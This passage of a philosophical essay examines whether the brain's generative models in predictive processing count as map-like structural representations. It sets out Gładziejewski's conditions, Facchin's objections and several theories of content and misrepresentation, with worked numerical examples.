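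These three points vary a good deal in strength. The overlap between imagery and perception is an observation, but it would also appear if imagery and perception used the same brain areas in different ways. The other two are hypotheses that assume a generative model and extend it to new cases, so they show more about what such a model could do than about what the brain does. Gładziejewski himself says the question is open, though he thinks complete detachment is fairly likely.

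The fourth feature, error detection, follows from the theory's account of learning. The brain can't compare its model directly with the world, but it can register that its actions keep producing signals it didn't predict. Similarly, a driver who keeps arriving at the wrong place can conclude that her map is wrong or that she has misjudged her position on it.

### Why he requires all four features

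A key exploits its similarity to a lock without representing the lock, and Gładziejewski thinks that guiding action in a detached way isn't enough for representation either. A timer that opens a henhouse door at six each morning has no contact with the sunrise, but few people would say that it represents the dawn. He therefore requires all the conditions together, a combination he considers safe from the known counterexamples "at least provisionally".

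Gładziejewski says that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation, because anything that meets them is similar enough to a map, but that something could lack one of them and still be a representation. He admits that the account is restrictive, but accepts this in order to meet Ramsey's challenge. The argument's weakness is that support for the list depends on how thoroughly people have searched for counterexamples. Some critics think they have already found receptors that meet all four conditions.

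Receptors also threaten the argument more directly, because someone could conclude that the brain just has a large collection of them and that talk of a model adds nothing. As the brain gets better at reducing prediction error, the mutual information between its states and the outside causes goes up, which means that each becomes a better guide to the other. The "tiger" variable becomes active when there are tigers about, much as the frog's cell fires when there are flies.

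Gładziejewski replies that what matters is how the correlation comes about. A fly makes the frog's cell fire, but on his account a tiger doesn't produce the tiger hypothesis that way. The brain generates the hypothesis itself and simulates the signals that should follow. On a popular version of the theory, only the error in this simulation travels upwards. The world's influence is "merely corrective". The simulation succeeds to the extent that the model's structure matches the world's, so the match explains the correlation.

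Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero point out that one thing can "predict" another simply by correlating with it, and that much of the evidence for predictive brains shows no more than this. Daniel Williams gives them a similar answer, saying that they leave out how the brain anticipates its signals so well, and that an inner model of the signals' source would explain it. This makes the model a good hypothesis, but the success of the predictions doesn't rule out other ways of producing them.

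A causal chain still runs from the tiger through the error signal to the revised hypothesis, so the reply to the receptor reading also needs some care. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski later describe predictive processing as a mixed strategy that includes detectors. They imagine two people crossing a city. One knows the way and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church, while the other follows satellite navigation. The surroundings control the first person's route, and the device largely controls the second's, although it needs a receiver to track her location. In the brain, they say, the sense organs are the detectors, and the model predicts their activity. They add that a model cut off from all detectors could go badly wrong with no way to correct it.

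### A narrower claim

In his chapter on implicit and explicit prediction, Gładziejewski accepts that some of what neuroscientists call predictive coding involves no map. His main example is the retina, where certain cells respond when the light at the centre of a small patch differs from the light around it. Neighbouring points in natural scenes usually have about the same brightness, so the cells in effect send on only the exceptions, which saves space in the optic nerve. The retina can be said to "predict" even brightness, but it doesn't estimate what is causing the light, and the errors it sends on don't correct any hypothesis of its own.

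He calls predictions of this kind implicit, meaning that the wiring suits a regularity in the world but no separate part of it stands for that regularity. Something similar may be true further along the visual system. The primary visual cortex has more neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal edges than to slanted ones, which matches how often such edges occur in natural scenes. Gładziejewski suggests that about the first 150 milliseconds of visual processing, when signals mostly travel one way, may rely on implicit predictions, and that explicit models come in once feedback begins. He describes this as speculative too.

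The comparison with maps then applies only to explicit generative models, in which identifiable parts of the brain carry the priors, the current estimates and the relations between causes and signals. This restriction is a concession to those who interpret predictive processing without representations, since they may be right about much of perception. The restriction also makes the claim easier to test, because a researcher can look for these parts and see what happens when they change.

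Gładziejewski still defends a realist view of the brain's representations in *Autoreferat*, a summary of his research that lists work up to 2023. He rejects both the view that predictive processing needs no representations and the view that they are only a useful way of talking. By then he also wanted to use the 2016 argument to explain how perception can give people reasons for their beliefs. He thinks perception could not do this if the brain's hypotheses were merely a convenient description.

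## Objections that the brain has no such map, or that too many things count as one

If the brain contains structural representations, as Gładziejewski believes, then some part of it must have the structure of whatever it represents. Finding that structure in a brain is much harder than drawing a diagram of the forest clearing, with a point for the tiger, another for the deer and an arrow between them. In 2021 the philosopher Marco Facchin published two main arguments against Gładziejewski's account. He argues first that nobody has shown that generative models resemble the world in the required way, and second that even if they did resemble it and met Gładziejewski's other conditions, that would not make them representations.

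### A graph cannot be a vehicle

Statisticians call a diagram like the one of the clearing a Bayesian network, a graph of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back to where they started. In a correct graph, each node stands for one variable, and an arrow joins two nodes exactly when their variables have the relevant relation, so the graph must resemble its target. According to Facchin, Gładziejewski relies on this fact to argue that generative models resemble the world, because they can be written as Bayesian networks and Bayesian networks resemble what they describe.

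Facchin objects that a vehicle has to be something concrete, while a graph is a mathematical object, a set of nodes and a set of edges. If only the graph resembles the world, Gładziejewski hasn't shown that any vehicle does. And if he counts the graph itself as the vehicle, nothing in the brain can exploit the resemblance, because neurons respond to physical properties and a set has none.

Facchin concludes that the claim about generative models is unjustified, not that it is false. Gładziejewski had left open how the brain encodes such models, so he could hardly deny the gap. But the objection affects only his application of the account to predictive processing. A rat could have an inner map of a maze even if nobody ever found a generative model in its brain.

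### Where the structure might be

One way to fill the gap is to match the graph with the brain's wiring. If the wiring resembles the graph and the graph resembles the world, then the wiring should resemble the world too, as long as both matches involve the same parts of the graph. Bastos and colleagues (2012) and Friston and colleagues (2017) matched graphs with circuits in the cortex. But Facchin points out that these graphs show how predictions and errors pass between groups of neurons, and that their nodes don't stand for tigers or anything else outside the brain. He adds that a diagram of inference assumes there are representations to draw inferences from, so it can't be used to prove that they exist. He accepts that a graph of some particular part of the world would fill the gap if somebody matched it with the brain, but he knew of none in the literature on predictive processing.

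Artificial neural networks are rough sketches of neural machinery, and some of them contain generative models. Researchers usually say that such a network stores its model in its connection weights. But these weights are superposed, meaning that the same weights store information about many things at once, which is a problem for treating the networks as better evidence.

A network with two inputs and one output is enough to show this. Suppose the output is an estimate of danger, calculated as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A tiger produces the inputs (1, 1) and a toy tiger produces (1, −1). To give the tiger a danger of 0.9 and the toy a danger of 0.1, the weights must satisfy

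w₁ + w₂ = 0.9 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.1

so w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. Now suppose the toys turn out to have sharp wires inside, and their danger goes up to 0.3. The weights become 0.6 and 0.3. Both have changed, although tigers are just as dangerous as before, so neither weight stores the danger of tigers on its own.

O'Brien and Opie's definition pairs each chosen part of the vehicle with its own part of the target, and Facchin argues that superposed weights can't satisfy it. Other definitions are looser, and Facchin allows several parts of a vehicle to correspond to one part of the target, as when several neurons stand for the same nest. But he doesn't allow one part of the vehicle to correspond to several parts of the target, and he explains why with a minimal case.

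Suppose a vehicle consists of two objects, a\* and b\*, in a relation R\*. The object a\* corresponds to a and R\* to R, but b\* corresponds to both b and c. Facchin says that the vehicle is accurate if either aRb or aRc is true, so its content is "aRb or aRc". For example, if a is a nest, b a stream, c a pond, and R the relation of being within 15 metres, the content is "the nest is within 15 metres of the stream or within 15 metres of the pond".

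| Nest near the stream? | Nest near the pond? | "Near the stream or near the pond" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Yes | No | Accurate |
| No | Yes | Accurate |
| No | No | Inaccurate |

On this view, an animal that sets out for the pond and finds it a kilometre away has made no mistake as long as the stream is close. If b\* corresponded to ten places, the vehicle would be wrong in only one of 1,024 possible cases. The same happens if R\* corresponds to two relations.

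This is a problem for anyone who accepts the "or", but Facchin gives no reason for preferring it to "and". If the animal relies on the same connection when it wants the stream and when it wants the pond, "aRb and aRc" seems at least as natural, and that content is wrong in three of the four cases. Another option is that the vehicle has two separate contents. In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, Facchin (2021) considers whether one vehicle could have several contents and concludes that this would not rescue the representational view.

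Another reply is that superposition rules out a match between single weights and single things, but not necessarily a match that involves combinations of weights. In the small network, neither weight corresponds to the danger of tigers, but their sum does, and their difference corresponds to the danger of toys. The network calculates that sum whenever its input is a tiger. Researchers have to examine a large network to find out whether it contains useful combinations of this kind.

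Another suggestion is to look for the resemblance in the network's activations instead of its weights. Paul Churchland, and O'Brien and Opie, argued that the space of a trained network's possible activations has the same structure as the things it has learned to classify. For example, the points for tigers and leopards might be closer together than the points for tigers and teapots. Facchin grants the resemblance but says that the space is as abstract as a graph. At any moment the network has only one activation, which is a single point in the space. That point may get its content from its position, but it doesn't have the structure of the whole space.

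Facchin also argues that if accuracy consists in resemblance, the weights must be among the parts that do the resembling, because training makes a network more accurate by changing its weights. This doesn't follow, since adjusting a printer can make the maps it prints more accurate without making its rollers part of the map. The point about abstractness is stronger, at least against anyone who, like Gładziejewski, requires a single vehicle with the right internal structure. It also matters for language models, because activations are among their candidate vehicles.

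Friston sometimes treats the whole brain as the model. He notes that the visual cortex has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is, and suggests that this reflects a separation between causes in the world. This vehicle is at least concrete, but Facchin objects that its content would be something like "the world", which doesn't help explain why somebody reaches for a cup. He adds that neuroscientists use "representation" for states of the brain, not for the brain itself. He also argues that such a vehicle could never be decoupled from its target, since a brain is always in some causal contact with the world. He thinks Kiefer and Hohwy's version, in which patterns of activity and their causal links match the target, has the same problem.

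The argument about decoupling seems to rule out too much, since it would imply that a globe doesn't represent the Earth. The Earth's gravity always acts on the globe, so the two are never out of causal contact. Presumably, a vehicle is decoupled if its target isn't correcting it while someone uses it. By that standard, a dreaming brain is decoupled from much of the world. Facchin's complaint about content is harder to answer.

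The last suggestion is that whatever runs a generative model must resemble the world, or the model would be useless. Facchin answers that an ordinary computer can run one using arbitrary symbols. The string of digits that stands for a tiger need not have anything in common with tigers, or be stored anywhere near the string that stands for deer. Facchin's doctoral thesis, *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing* (2021), extends the list of attempted repairs to nine and rejects them all.

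Writers on predictive processing use "model" for very different things, including the whole brain, the connections between neurons, and even part of the spinal cord. They also tend not to distinguish between being a model and encoding one. Facchin's hard drive, for example, encodes several drafts of his paper but isn't itself a draft. If the brain merely encodes a generative model, predictive processing could be true, and could even involve representations, without any part of the brain resembling the world.

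### Receptors that meet all four conditions

Facchin's other argument is more threatening because it would also apply to the rat's map of the maze. Most people in this debate agree that receptors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat, don't function as representations. Facchin argues that some receptors nevertheless meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. If so, meeting those conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

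The first two conditions require a resemblance that the system exploits. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argued that a thermostat doesn't exploit the resemblance between the strip's shapes and the temperatures, since one could scramble the order of the shapes without harm. Facchin replies that their order in time can't be scrambled without harm. Suppose a room is at 17 °C at one o'clock, 18 °C at two and 19 °C at three. If the strip bends into the shapes for 17, 19 and 18 °C instead, the furnace will do the wrong thing at two and at three. He concludes that every working receptor exploits at least a resemblance between two sequences of events. He says the same about the vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls have to come in the same order as the predators.

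But the furnace responds only to the strip's present shape. It doesn't compare that shape with the one an hour earlier, just as a vervet doesn't compare the pitch of two calls. The sequence of shapes matches the sequence of temperatures because the strip was accurate at each hour, and the match explains nothing that those individual successes don't. So Facchin has shown that a working receptor always has this resemblance over time, but not that the system is sensitive to it.

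For the condition about decoupling, he turns to robots:

- **Cube-gathering robots.** The DidaBots, which researchers built in the 1990s, push cubes into heaps. Their sensors face sideways, so a robot can't detect a cube directly in front of it. It pushes that cube along until a sensor detects another cube at the side, and then turns away and leaves the first one there. While it pushes, its behaviour depends on sensors that are in contact with no cube.
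- **A target-tracking robot.** Harvey and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a network that follows a moving target. When the target is out of sight, a touch receptor that feeds its own noisy output back into itself makes the robot spin round and look for it.

These examples are ingenious, but neither receptor does what a map does for somebody planning a trip. She can use the map to learn about a town she can't see, whereas the spinning robot has no information about where its target is. Facchin's own condition is that a representation must be able to guide action through its resemblance while it is decoupled. The robots' receptors guide action while decoupled, but it is hard to see what resemblance is guiding the action at that moment.

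Facchin's example of error detection is a robot built by Simon Bovet. It has a separate network for each sense and for movement. In each network, one group of units registers the current signal, another registers the signal predicted by the other networks, and a third registers the difference. These differences drive the motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze by relying on a link between touch and movement rather than one between vision and movement. At the start of a trial, the reward was in another arm of the maze, out of causal contact with the robot. Facchin therefore thinks the robot's receptors meet all four conditions together.

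He then describes an imaginary smoke detector to show that meeting them isn't enough. The detector hangs on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce a heavy toxic gas that stays near the floor. The detector can't sense the gas, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm rings and keeps it ringing after the smoke has gone. If each minute of fire produces enough gas to linger for two minutes, and adds enough charge for two more minutes of ringing, then after a ten-minute fire the alarm rings for another 20 minutes and stops when the gas has cleared. The charge matches the amount of gas although the two never interact.

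The engineer also adds a timer and a heat sensor. If the alarm goes off but the room doesn't get warmer within a set time, the timer cuts the power, because there was probably no fire. Facchin says the capacitor now meets all four conditions but is still only a battery for the alarm. He also points out that the timer didn't change how the capacitor works, and asks why adding it should turn the capacitor into a representation.

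That question needs an answer, because Gładziejewski required error detection mainly to exclude counterexamples. The example is less convincing about the capacitor itself. The heat sensor can reveal that there was no fire, but if the ventilation broke down and the gas lingered for hours, the alarm would still stop after 20 minutes and nothing in the device would detect the mistake. Some people may also think that the charge does represent the gas, in a very simple way.

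### A difference of degree

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, see the same overlap but draw a more favorable conclusion. They argue that indicators, roughly what Ramsey calls receptors, are a limiting case of structural representations, so either both kinds count as representations or neither does.

Their main argument is that if a match between an internal state and the world explains success in either the thermostat or the frog, it explains success in both. The distinction between action and success applies to each. Gluing the thermostat's strip to something rigid would keep its shape fixed whatever the temperature, and the furnace would go on responding to that shape. Stimulating the frog's cell directly would make the frog snap with no fly there. But the thermostat keeps the room at the right temperature only if the strip matches the temperature,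 and the frog catches flies only if the cell's firing matches the presence of flies.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only structural representations can explain success, but it leaves some differences between a map and a collection of indicators. A map's user can work out new things from the relations between its parts. Ten points on a map give the distances between 45 pairs of places, including pairs that nobody measured when making the map, while ten indicators, each wired to its own response, give ten responses. The ability to work out new things in this way may well come in degrees, as Nirshberg and Shapiro would expect. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* also supports a continuous view, since it extends an account of simple cases such as thermometers to cover maps.

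In 2023, Lee and Calder tried to answer Facchin's challenge. A defender who accepts his examples could try to save the account by adding a fifth condition, but nobody has found a good candidate, and Facchin thinks the existing four are already so demanding that few theories in cognitive science satisfy them. Requiring a stricter resemblance, such as isomorphism, doesn't help either, because the states of a thermostat are isomorphic to the temperatures they indicate. A more promising reply is to spell out the existing conditions, for instance by asking how many relations the system uses and whether it still uses them when the target is absent. A defender could also accept that a few elaborate receptors are representations. This would not lead to panrepresentationalism, because a firing pin and a frog's cell still fail the conditions about decoupling and error.

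### Four things called structural representations

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin later withdrew the claim that receptors work like maps. He now thinks philosophers have used "structural representation" for four different things and have often switched between them without noticing.

| Type | What has the same structure as the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The parts of a single vehicle | A map of Europe |
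| Simulation | The steps of a computation | A program that subtracts a shop's sales from its stock |
| Space | The full range of an indicator's states | The possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer |
| Dynamics | The order in time of an indicator's states | A garage-door sensor switching on and off |

A thermometer reading of 20 °C has no internal structure that matches the temperature, so it isn't a map. Only the whole range of readings, or a series over time, has the right structure. The 2021 argument relied on confusing maps with dynamics, and without that step it no longer shows that ordinary receptors meet Gładziejewski's conditions. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2024) proposes his own fivefold division, which Facchin takes to be a finer classification of spaces.

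Despite this change of mind, Facchin keeps the objection about vehicles. He still thinks maps are hard to find in predictive processing networks, and he advises people who want representations there to look for simulations. Simulations would deal with the case of the computer that uses arbitrary symbols. Its symbol for a tiger needn't resemble a tiger, provided that the step from "tiger here" to "deer bolts" corresponds to what tigers and deer do. But the computation itself then becomes the representation, so one can no longer describe the brain as performing computations on structural representations that it already has.

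Facchin doesn't believe in representations of any of these kinds. In his paper on anti-representationalism, he examines Bovet's robot and finds no vehicle in its activations, its connections, or the network as a whole. He requires a vehicle to represent one definite thing in the world, not the signals that thing causes. The robot has learned how its sensor readings change when it moves, which he regards as a skill rather than a description of anything. He expects the same of more complex systems. But Bovet's networks have no hidden units between input and output, so they have no obvious place to keep a variable for a hidden cause. According to predictive processing, the brain has many levels of such variables, so this robot is about the least favourable case one could choose for finding them.

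## What the model is about and how it can be wrong

Even if neuroscientists found a brain structure that met all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, it would still have to meet Facchin's demand that a vehicle represent one definite thing. What the structure represents also determines what counts as a mistake. If its "tiger" variable represents anything that looks like a tiger, a brain that activates it in front of a plush tiger has made no mistake.

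### Content from a place in the whole

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, look for the answer inside the system. They start from the idea that a structural match holds between wholes. A dot on a map isn't much like a city, and it stands for Warsaw rather than Kraków because of where it lies among the other dots. Similarly, a variable in a generative model gets its content from its place in the model, so working out what one variable represents requires working out what the others represent.

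A variable's place in a generative model is the part it plays in inference. The walker's "tiger" variable becomes more probable when she hears hoofbeats, and it predicts that any deer nearby will bolt. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore consider their view close to functional-role theories, according to which a thought's content depends on the inferences that lead to and from it, such as the inference from "it's raining" to "the street is wet". Such inferences follow regularities in the world, so a system that makes many good ones will have a structure like the world's.

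The view is internalist, meaning that content depends on what is inside the system. Imagination is one of the main reasons for it, since people can plan a route through an imaginary city whose streets have never affected anybody. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that a model primarily represents a possible world with a certain causal structure. Perception and action are the special case in which the system applies the model to the actual world, which may or may not fit it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tie structural representation to success in dealing with one's surroundings, which could be taken to mean instead that a model represents only things its owner interacts with.

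Rival theories explain a state's content by its relations to things outside the system. On causal theories, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Teleosemantics narrows this down by appealing to the functions that natural selection or learning has given the state. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that a well-trained "tiger" variable will tend to be active when tigers are nearby, and that researchers can use this to find out what the variable represents. But they think this correlation is only a predictable effect of the structural match and does not give the variable its content.

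Suppose Hohwy's evil scientist plays recorded signals to a brain, and one stretch of the recording regularly activates the brain's "tiger" variable. A simple causal theory implies that the variable represents that stretch of the recording, so the brain is right whenever the stretch is playing. It seems more natural to say, as the internalist view implies, that the variable represents a tiger in a possible forest and that the brain is wrong about nearly everything.

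The case is less clear if the scientist runs a simulated forest, in which simulated tigers frighten simulated deer. The model would then match the causes of its signals as well as it would match a real forest, and nothing in its internal structure would favour the real one. An internalist could answer that a model's content differs from its target. If two housing estates are built to the same plan, a map of one fits the other, and a visitor's location determines which estate she is using the map for. This answer is reasonable, but an internalist who gives it concedes that something outside the model determines which world the model is being used to deal with.

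### What the mathematics leaves open

Predictive processing comes with equations, and one might hope to learn from them what the variables stand for. Take the growl that the model predicted at 60 decibels and the ear registered at 64. Write m for the prediction, x for the reading, and πₘ and πₓ for their precisions. Bayes' rule, with bell-shaped noise, then gives

new estimate = m + πₓ / (πₘ + πₓ) × (x − m)

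If the two are equally precise, the fraction is 1/2 and the estimate moves to 62. If the reading is much more precise, the estimate moves nearly all the way to 64.

In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese applies Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content to such calculations. The mathematical content of the states here is the numbers 60, 64 and 62. Their cognitive content is what the numbers measure, in this case the loudness of a growl, though the same calculation could estimate the speed of a car. Egan's example is a cash register. When a customer buys an apple and a pear for one euro each, the register's states stand for the numbers 1, 1 and 2, and also for the two prices and the amount due.

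The mathematics does rule out some interpretations. Doubling the price of the apple would give the right total in this case, but the register adds, so it can't be interpreted as doubling. More complex calculations rule out more interpretations. Wiese thinks that most current models in predictive processing are so general that they rule out rather few. Egan regards cognitive content as a gloss that theorists add to make an explanation easier to follow. Wiese takes no position on that, but points out that someone can accept her distinction and still believe that cognitive content is real.

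The calculation for the growl is a case of Bayesian inference, but it contains no probabilities. Wiese therefore amends the claim that a generative model resembles the world in its likelihoods, dynamics and priors. Predictive processing requires the brain to have a function from causes to signals, because the brain couldn't compute a prediction without one, but it doesn't require variables for likelihoods or priors. On the amended account, the model resembles the world in how its variables depend on one another.

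But other theories also posit this kind of resemblance. The philosopher Rick Grush proposed that the brain contains emulators, circuits that behave like another system, such as an arm. The emulator receives a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts the sensory feedback from the arm before it arrives. The same equations describe the emulator and the arm, and the brain corrects its estimate by comparing the predicted feedback with the actual feedback. Wiese argues that if predictive processing adds anything of its own to a theory of content, it must do so through more specific features, such as its hierarchy of levels.

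Dolega argues in *Moderate Predictive Processing* that the hierarchy makes it unclear what a middle level models. Since each level predicts only the level below, a middle level might be estimating causes in the world, or only what its neighbour receives from further down, in which case it would be a model of part of the brain. In some versions of the theory, the neighbouring levels fully determine a level's state, so researchers can explain everything the level does without mentioning anything outside the brain. A defender can reply that the chain of levels ends at the sense organs, and that each level has to match the sources of the signals there to predict well. Dolega answers that this reply again relies on resemblance, which is too easy to achieve.

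He also doubts that learning always produces variables with counterparts in the world. Suppose that church bells ring at seven every morning, just as the smell of bread reaches the street, and somebody's model attributes both to a single cause. The model predicts well until the baker goes on holiday, yet its variable for the common cause corresponds to nothing. Such cases may be rare, since organisms that are badly wrong about their surroundings tend not to live long, but they are a good test for theories of content. A causal theorist has to decide whether the variable represents the bells, the bakery or both. An internalist can say more simply that it represents a common cause that doesn't exist.

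Dolega concludes that generative models function as representations, but that nobody has yet shown what they represent. He takes seriously Ramsey's suggestion that structure could explain why something is a representation, and functions could help determine its content.

### Resemblance for models, function for signals

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, use both ideas but apply them differently. They think the models at each level get their content from resemblance, as Gładziejewski says, while the predictions and errors that pass between levels get theirs from what selection or learning has shaped them to do. They defend this mixture by arguing that cognitive scientists already use several notions of representation, and that philosophers should clarify these instead of looking for one that covers every case.

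Their account of the signals comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan and involves a sender, a receiver and a signal between them. The receiver has a proper function, which is the effect that evolution or learning has kept it for. Whether it succeeds depends on some state of the world that it can respond to only through the signal. If it does better by responding to the signal than by ignoring it, the signal must be connected with that state. Teleosemantics identifies this connection as representation, and the signal's content is that the world is in the state the receiver's response needs in order to work.

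Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. A high level of its model sends down a prediction of how the pressed lever will feel, and lower levels turn this into movement. The prediction describes the lever and also directs the rat to press it. The description is false at first, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever yet, and the resulting error prompts the movement. Pain and Mann mention another interpretation, that the prediction is about the near future and the rat makes it true. They adopt the first interpretation but leave open whether they should switch to the second.

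We can treat the higher level as the sender even though it is further from the world than the level it is supposed to inform. Pain and Mann compare it to an analyst who never leaves the house and gets letters from many forgetful servants. In time the analyst knows more than any one of them and can tell them things they have forgotten or never knew.

Pain and Mann's choice of function is harder to defend. They say the proper function of a level is at least to minimize prediction error. They equate this with representing the world accurately, because a system that reduces its error increases the mutual information between its states and their causes. But two effects can occur together without both being functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is there because it pumps. If selection retained a level only because it kept errors low, it isn't obvious why its signals should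 be about levers rather than other signals. Pain and Mann have a partial answer, which is that the rat learned because it got food, and it got food by pressing a real lever.

The division of labour itself is sensible, because an error signal such as "4 decibels too low" is a single quantity. It has no internal parts that could match anything, so a theory of maps can explain little about it.

### A wrong map and a wrong position

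Someone can get lost in New York because her map is wrong, or because she has an accurate map but thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. Gładziejewski applies the same distinction to generative models. A model may be inaccurate, for instance because it cannot tell real tigers from toys. Or it may be accurate but misapplied, as when poor light makes a walker mistake a real tiger for a toy.

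Both mistakes can lead to the same failure, and the brain can't check from outside which it has made, or whether it has made one at all. Mark Bickhard, who explains representation in terms of action, argues that a system must nevertheless be able to detect some of its own errors. When only an experimenter can tell that a frog has snapped at a pellet instead of a fly, the mistake makes no difference to the frog and can't explain how the frog might learn to do better.

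Gładziejewski answers that failed action shows up as prediction error, as it would for the walker who hugs a live tiger. If the error is large enough, given its precision, the brain starts looking for a better hypothesis. This sign is fallible, because a brain that represents the world correctly may still miscalculate the difference between the predicted and actual signals, and so register an error where there is none.

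On his definition, a system misrepresents when it selects a hypothesis that doesn't match the actual cause of its signals and, as a result, acts in ways that produce a lot of prediction error in the long run. This explains how a system could detect misrepresentation, but it seems to exclude some genuine mistakes. Suppose a map shows a swamp where there is dry land, and everybody who uses the map walks round the place. The map is wrong even though no journey fails because of it. Similarly, a person who runs away from every toy tiger is mistaken even if running away never exposes the mistake. It would be better to say that a false hypothesis is an error regardless of its consequences, and that the system can detect the error only if it leads to prediction error.

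### Two measures of misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy propose to measure misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same hypotheses:

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(h) ln(a(h) / b(h))

The sum runs over every hypothesis h. The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

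Their proposal involves three sets of probabilities. The brain's generative model implies a posterior p(h|e), where e is the evidence. The brain approximates that posterior with q(h). The causes in the world actually have probabilities c(h). For the striped shape that keeps still, the model's posterior probability for a tiger was 2/3. Suppose the brain's approximation has only reached 0.5, and that 95 per cent of such shapes in this forest are tigers.

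| | Tiger | Toy |
|---|---|---|
| q(h), the brain's current estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p(h\|e), what its model implies | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| c(h), the actual frequency | 0.95 | 0.05 |

One measure compares the first two rows and so stays inside the system:

KL(q(h)‖p(h|e)) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.667) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.333) ≈ 0.06 nats

The other compares the model with the world:

KL(p(h|e)‖c(h)) = 0.667 ln(0.667 / 0.95) + 0.333 ln(0.333 / 0.05) ≈ 0.40 nats

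If the brain finishes its inference, q becomes equal to p and the internal measure falls to zero, but the external measure stays at 0.40. The brain is still wrong about how common tigers are among the shapes that keep still.

Only an outside observer could work out the external measure, and even she would have trouble finding c. Kiefer and Hohwy say that the internal one is accessible from the animal's own perspective, which would meet Bickhard's demand. This is nearly right, because the brain can tell that it is getting closer to its model's answer, though not how far it still has to go. It can calculate a quantity L = Σ q(h) ln(p(e, h) / q(h)), where p(e, h) is the probability of the evidence and the hypothesis together. In the example, these joint probabilities are 0.18 for a tiger and 0.09 for a toy, and L is about −1.37. The internal divergence is the gap between L and ln p(e), which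 is ln 0.27, or about −1.31. Adjusting q to raise L narrows the gap by the same amount. But to know how wide the gap is, the brain would need p(e), which is usually too hard to calculate.

Changing the sign of L gives 1.37, the total that the brain tries to reduce. Only 0.06 of this comes from poor inference. The other 1.31 arises because the model gives stillness a low probability. The total doesn't show whether the model is wrong or something unusual has just happened.

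Kiefer and Hohwy think that the internal measure will nonetheless tend to track the external one over time. The world produces the signals that train the model, so the world in effect supervises the learning. This works in many cases, but it can fail completely when the evidence is poor. The model assumes that tigers keep still with probability 0.2 and toys with probability 0.9. Suppose the true figures are 0.285 and 0.135, because the wind in this forest hardly ever drops. Nine in ten of the shapes are tigers, as the model assumes, so the true frequency of stillness is

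0.9 × 0.285 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.2565 + 0.0135 = 0.27

The model predicts exactly this. Tigers make up 95 per cent of the still shapes (0.2565 / 0.27), whereas the model's figure is 67 per cent. A creature that noticed only whether shapes moved could watch for a lifetime without discovering the error.

An earlier measure, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983, compares only the predicted signals with the actual ones, so it would be zero here. Kiefer and Hohwy consider this a reason to compare hypotheses about causes instead. They also say that in real cases the chance of two different causal structures producing the same signals is negligible. That is plausible for an animal that can also listen, sniff and prod the shape, but they don't show that it is true. If the animal's model is secluded, these extra tests only give it more signals, not direct access to their causes.

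The external measure is awkward in two ways. If there were no toys in the forest, c(toy) would be zero and the divergence would be infinite, even if the model gave toys a probability of one in a million. The formula also needs the same list of hypotheses on both sides, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that lacks one of the world's causes. Kiefer and Hohwy discuss a system that has a single hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", for two sorts of animal. They argue that this is error rather than ignorance, even though every dog is a dog or a sheep. If dogs in the area stand about 50 centimetres tall and sheep about 80, a system that fits one bell curve to both will predict that most animals are about 65 centimetres tall, when hardly any are.

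This is persuasive about the heights, because the system makes a definite prediction and gets it wrong. But it doesn't show that every omission is an error, since a tourist map can leave out individual houses without implying that the town has none.

In *Enactivism and predictive processing*, Kirchhoff and Robertson object that the divergence measures only information, which doesn't amount to content. Radical enactivists make the same complaint about natural relations in general. A defender of the proposal can reply that the divergence is meant to measure how wrong a representation is, and that the content is supposed to come from the model's structure.

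### Whether revising a model is recognizing an error

A system can't tell from a failed action whether its map or its position on the map is wrong, but Gładziejewski suggests that its response can show which one it treats as wrong. A system that changes its model's parameters or simplifies the model is treating it as inaccurate, while one that keeps the model and switches to another hypothesis is treating it as misapplied.

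Revision alone is weak evidence that a system has recognized a mistake. When the striped shape kept still, the probability of a tiger fell from 0.9 to 2/3, but 0.9 was the right figure before that evidence came in. A system can also revise the wrong thing. The visitor in Brooklyn might redraw her accurate map of Manhattan, and on Gładziejewski's suggestion this would count as recognizing an inaccuracy that the map doesn't have.

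Selective revision would be a more convincing sign. Kiefer and Hohwy describe a listener who has learned where a neighbour's dog usually barks. One day the barks come from somewhere else. She should quickly revise her estimate of where the dog is if the owner is out walking it, but mostly ignore the discrepancy if heavy traffic is drowning out the sound. A model that includes the owner and the traffic can adjust how much it learns from each error, although no single error shows its cause. Over a longer period, a system could distinguish mistakes about position from mistakes in the map in the same way. Errors due to a wrong position should stop once the traveller finds out where she is, whereas errors due to a wrong map come back whenever she returns to the same street.

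Pain and Mann go further and argue that a prediction error itself represents inaccuracy. They start from Shea's argument about brain signals that compare expected reward with the reward received. Suppose an animal expects 5 drops of juice and gets 3. The error is −2, and if the animal learns at a rate of 0.1, its next expectation is 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.8. The signal helps because it correctly indicates how far off the expectation was. Shea concludes that the signal is a metarepresentation, a representation of how accurate another representation is, and Pain and Mann extend this conclusion to the errors in a predictive hierarchy.

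Pain and Mann argue that a model gets its content from resemblance and only its accuracy from error correction. This answers the possible objection that the error signal comes first and the model depends on it for its content. A newborn brain, for example, could start with a rough built-in structure that already resembles the world a little.

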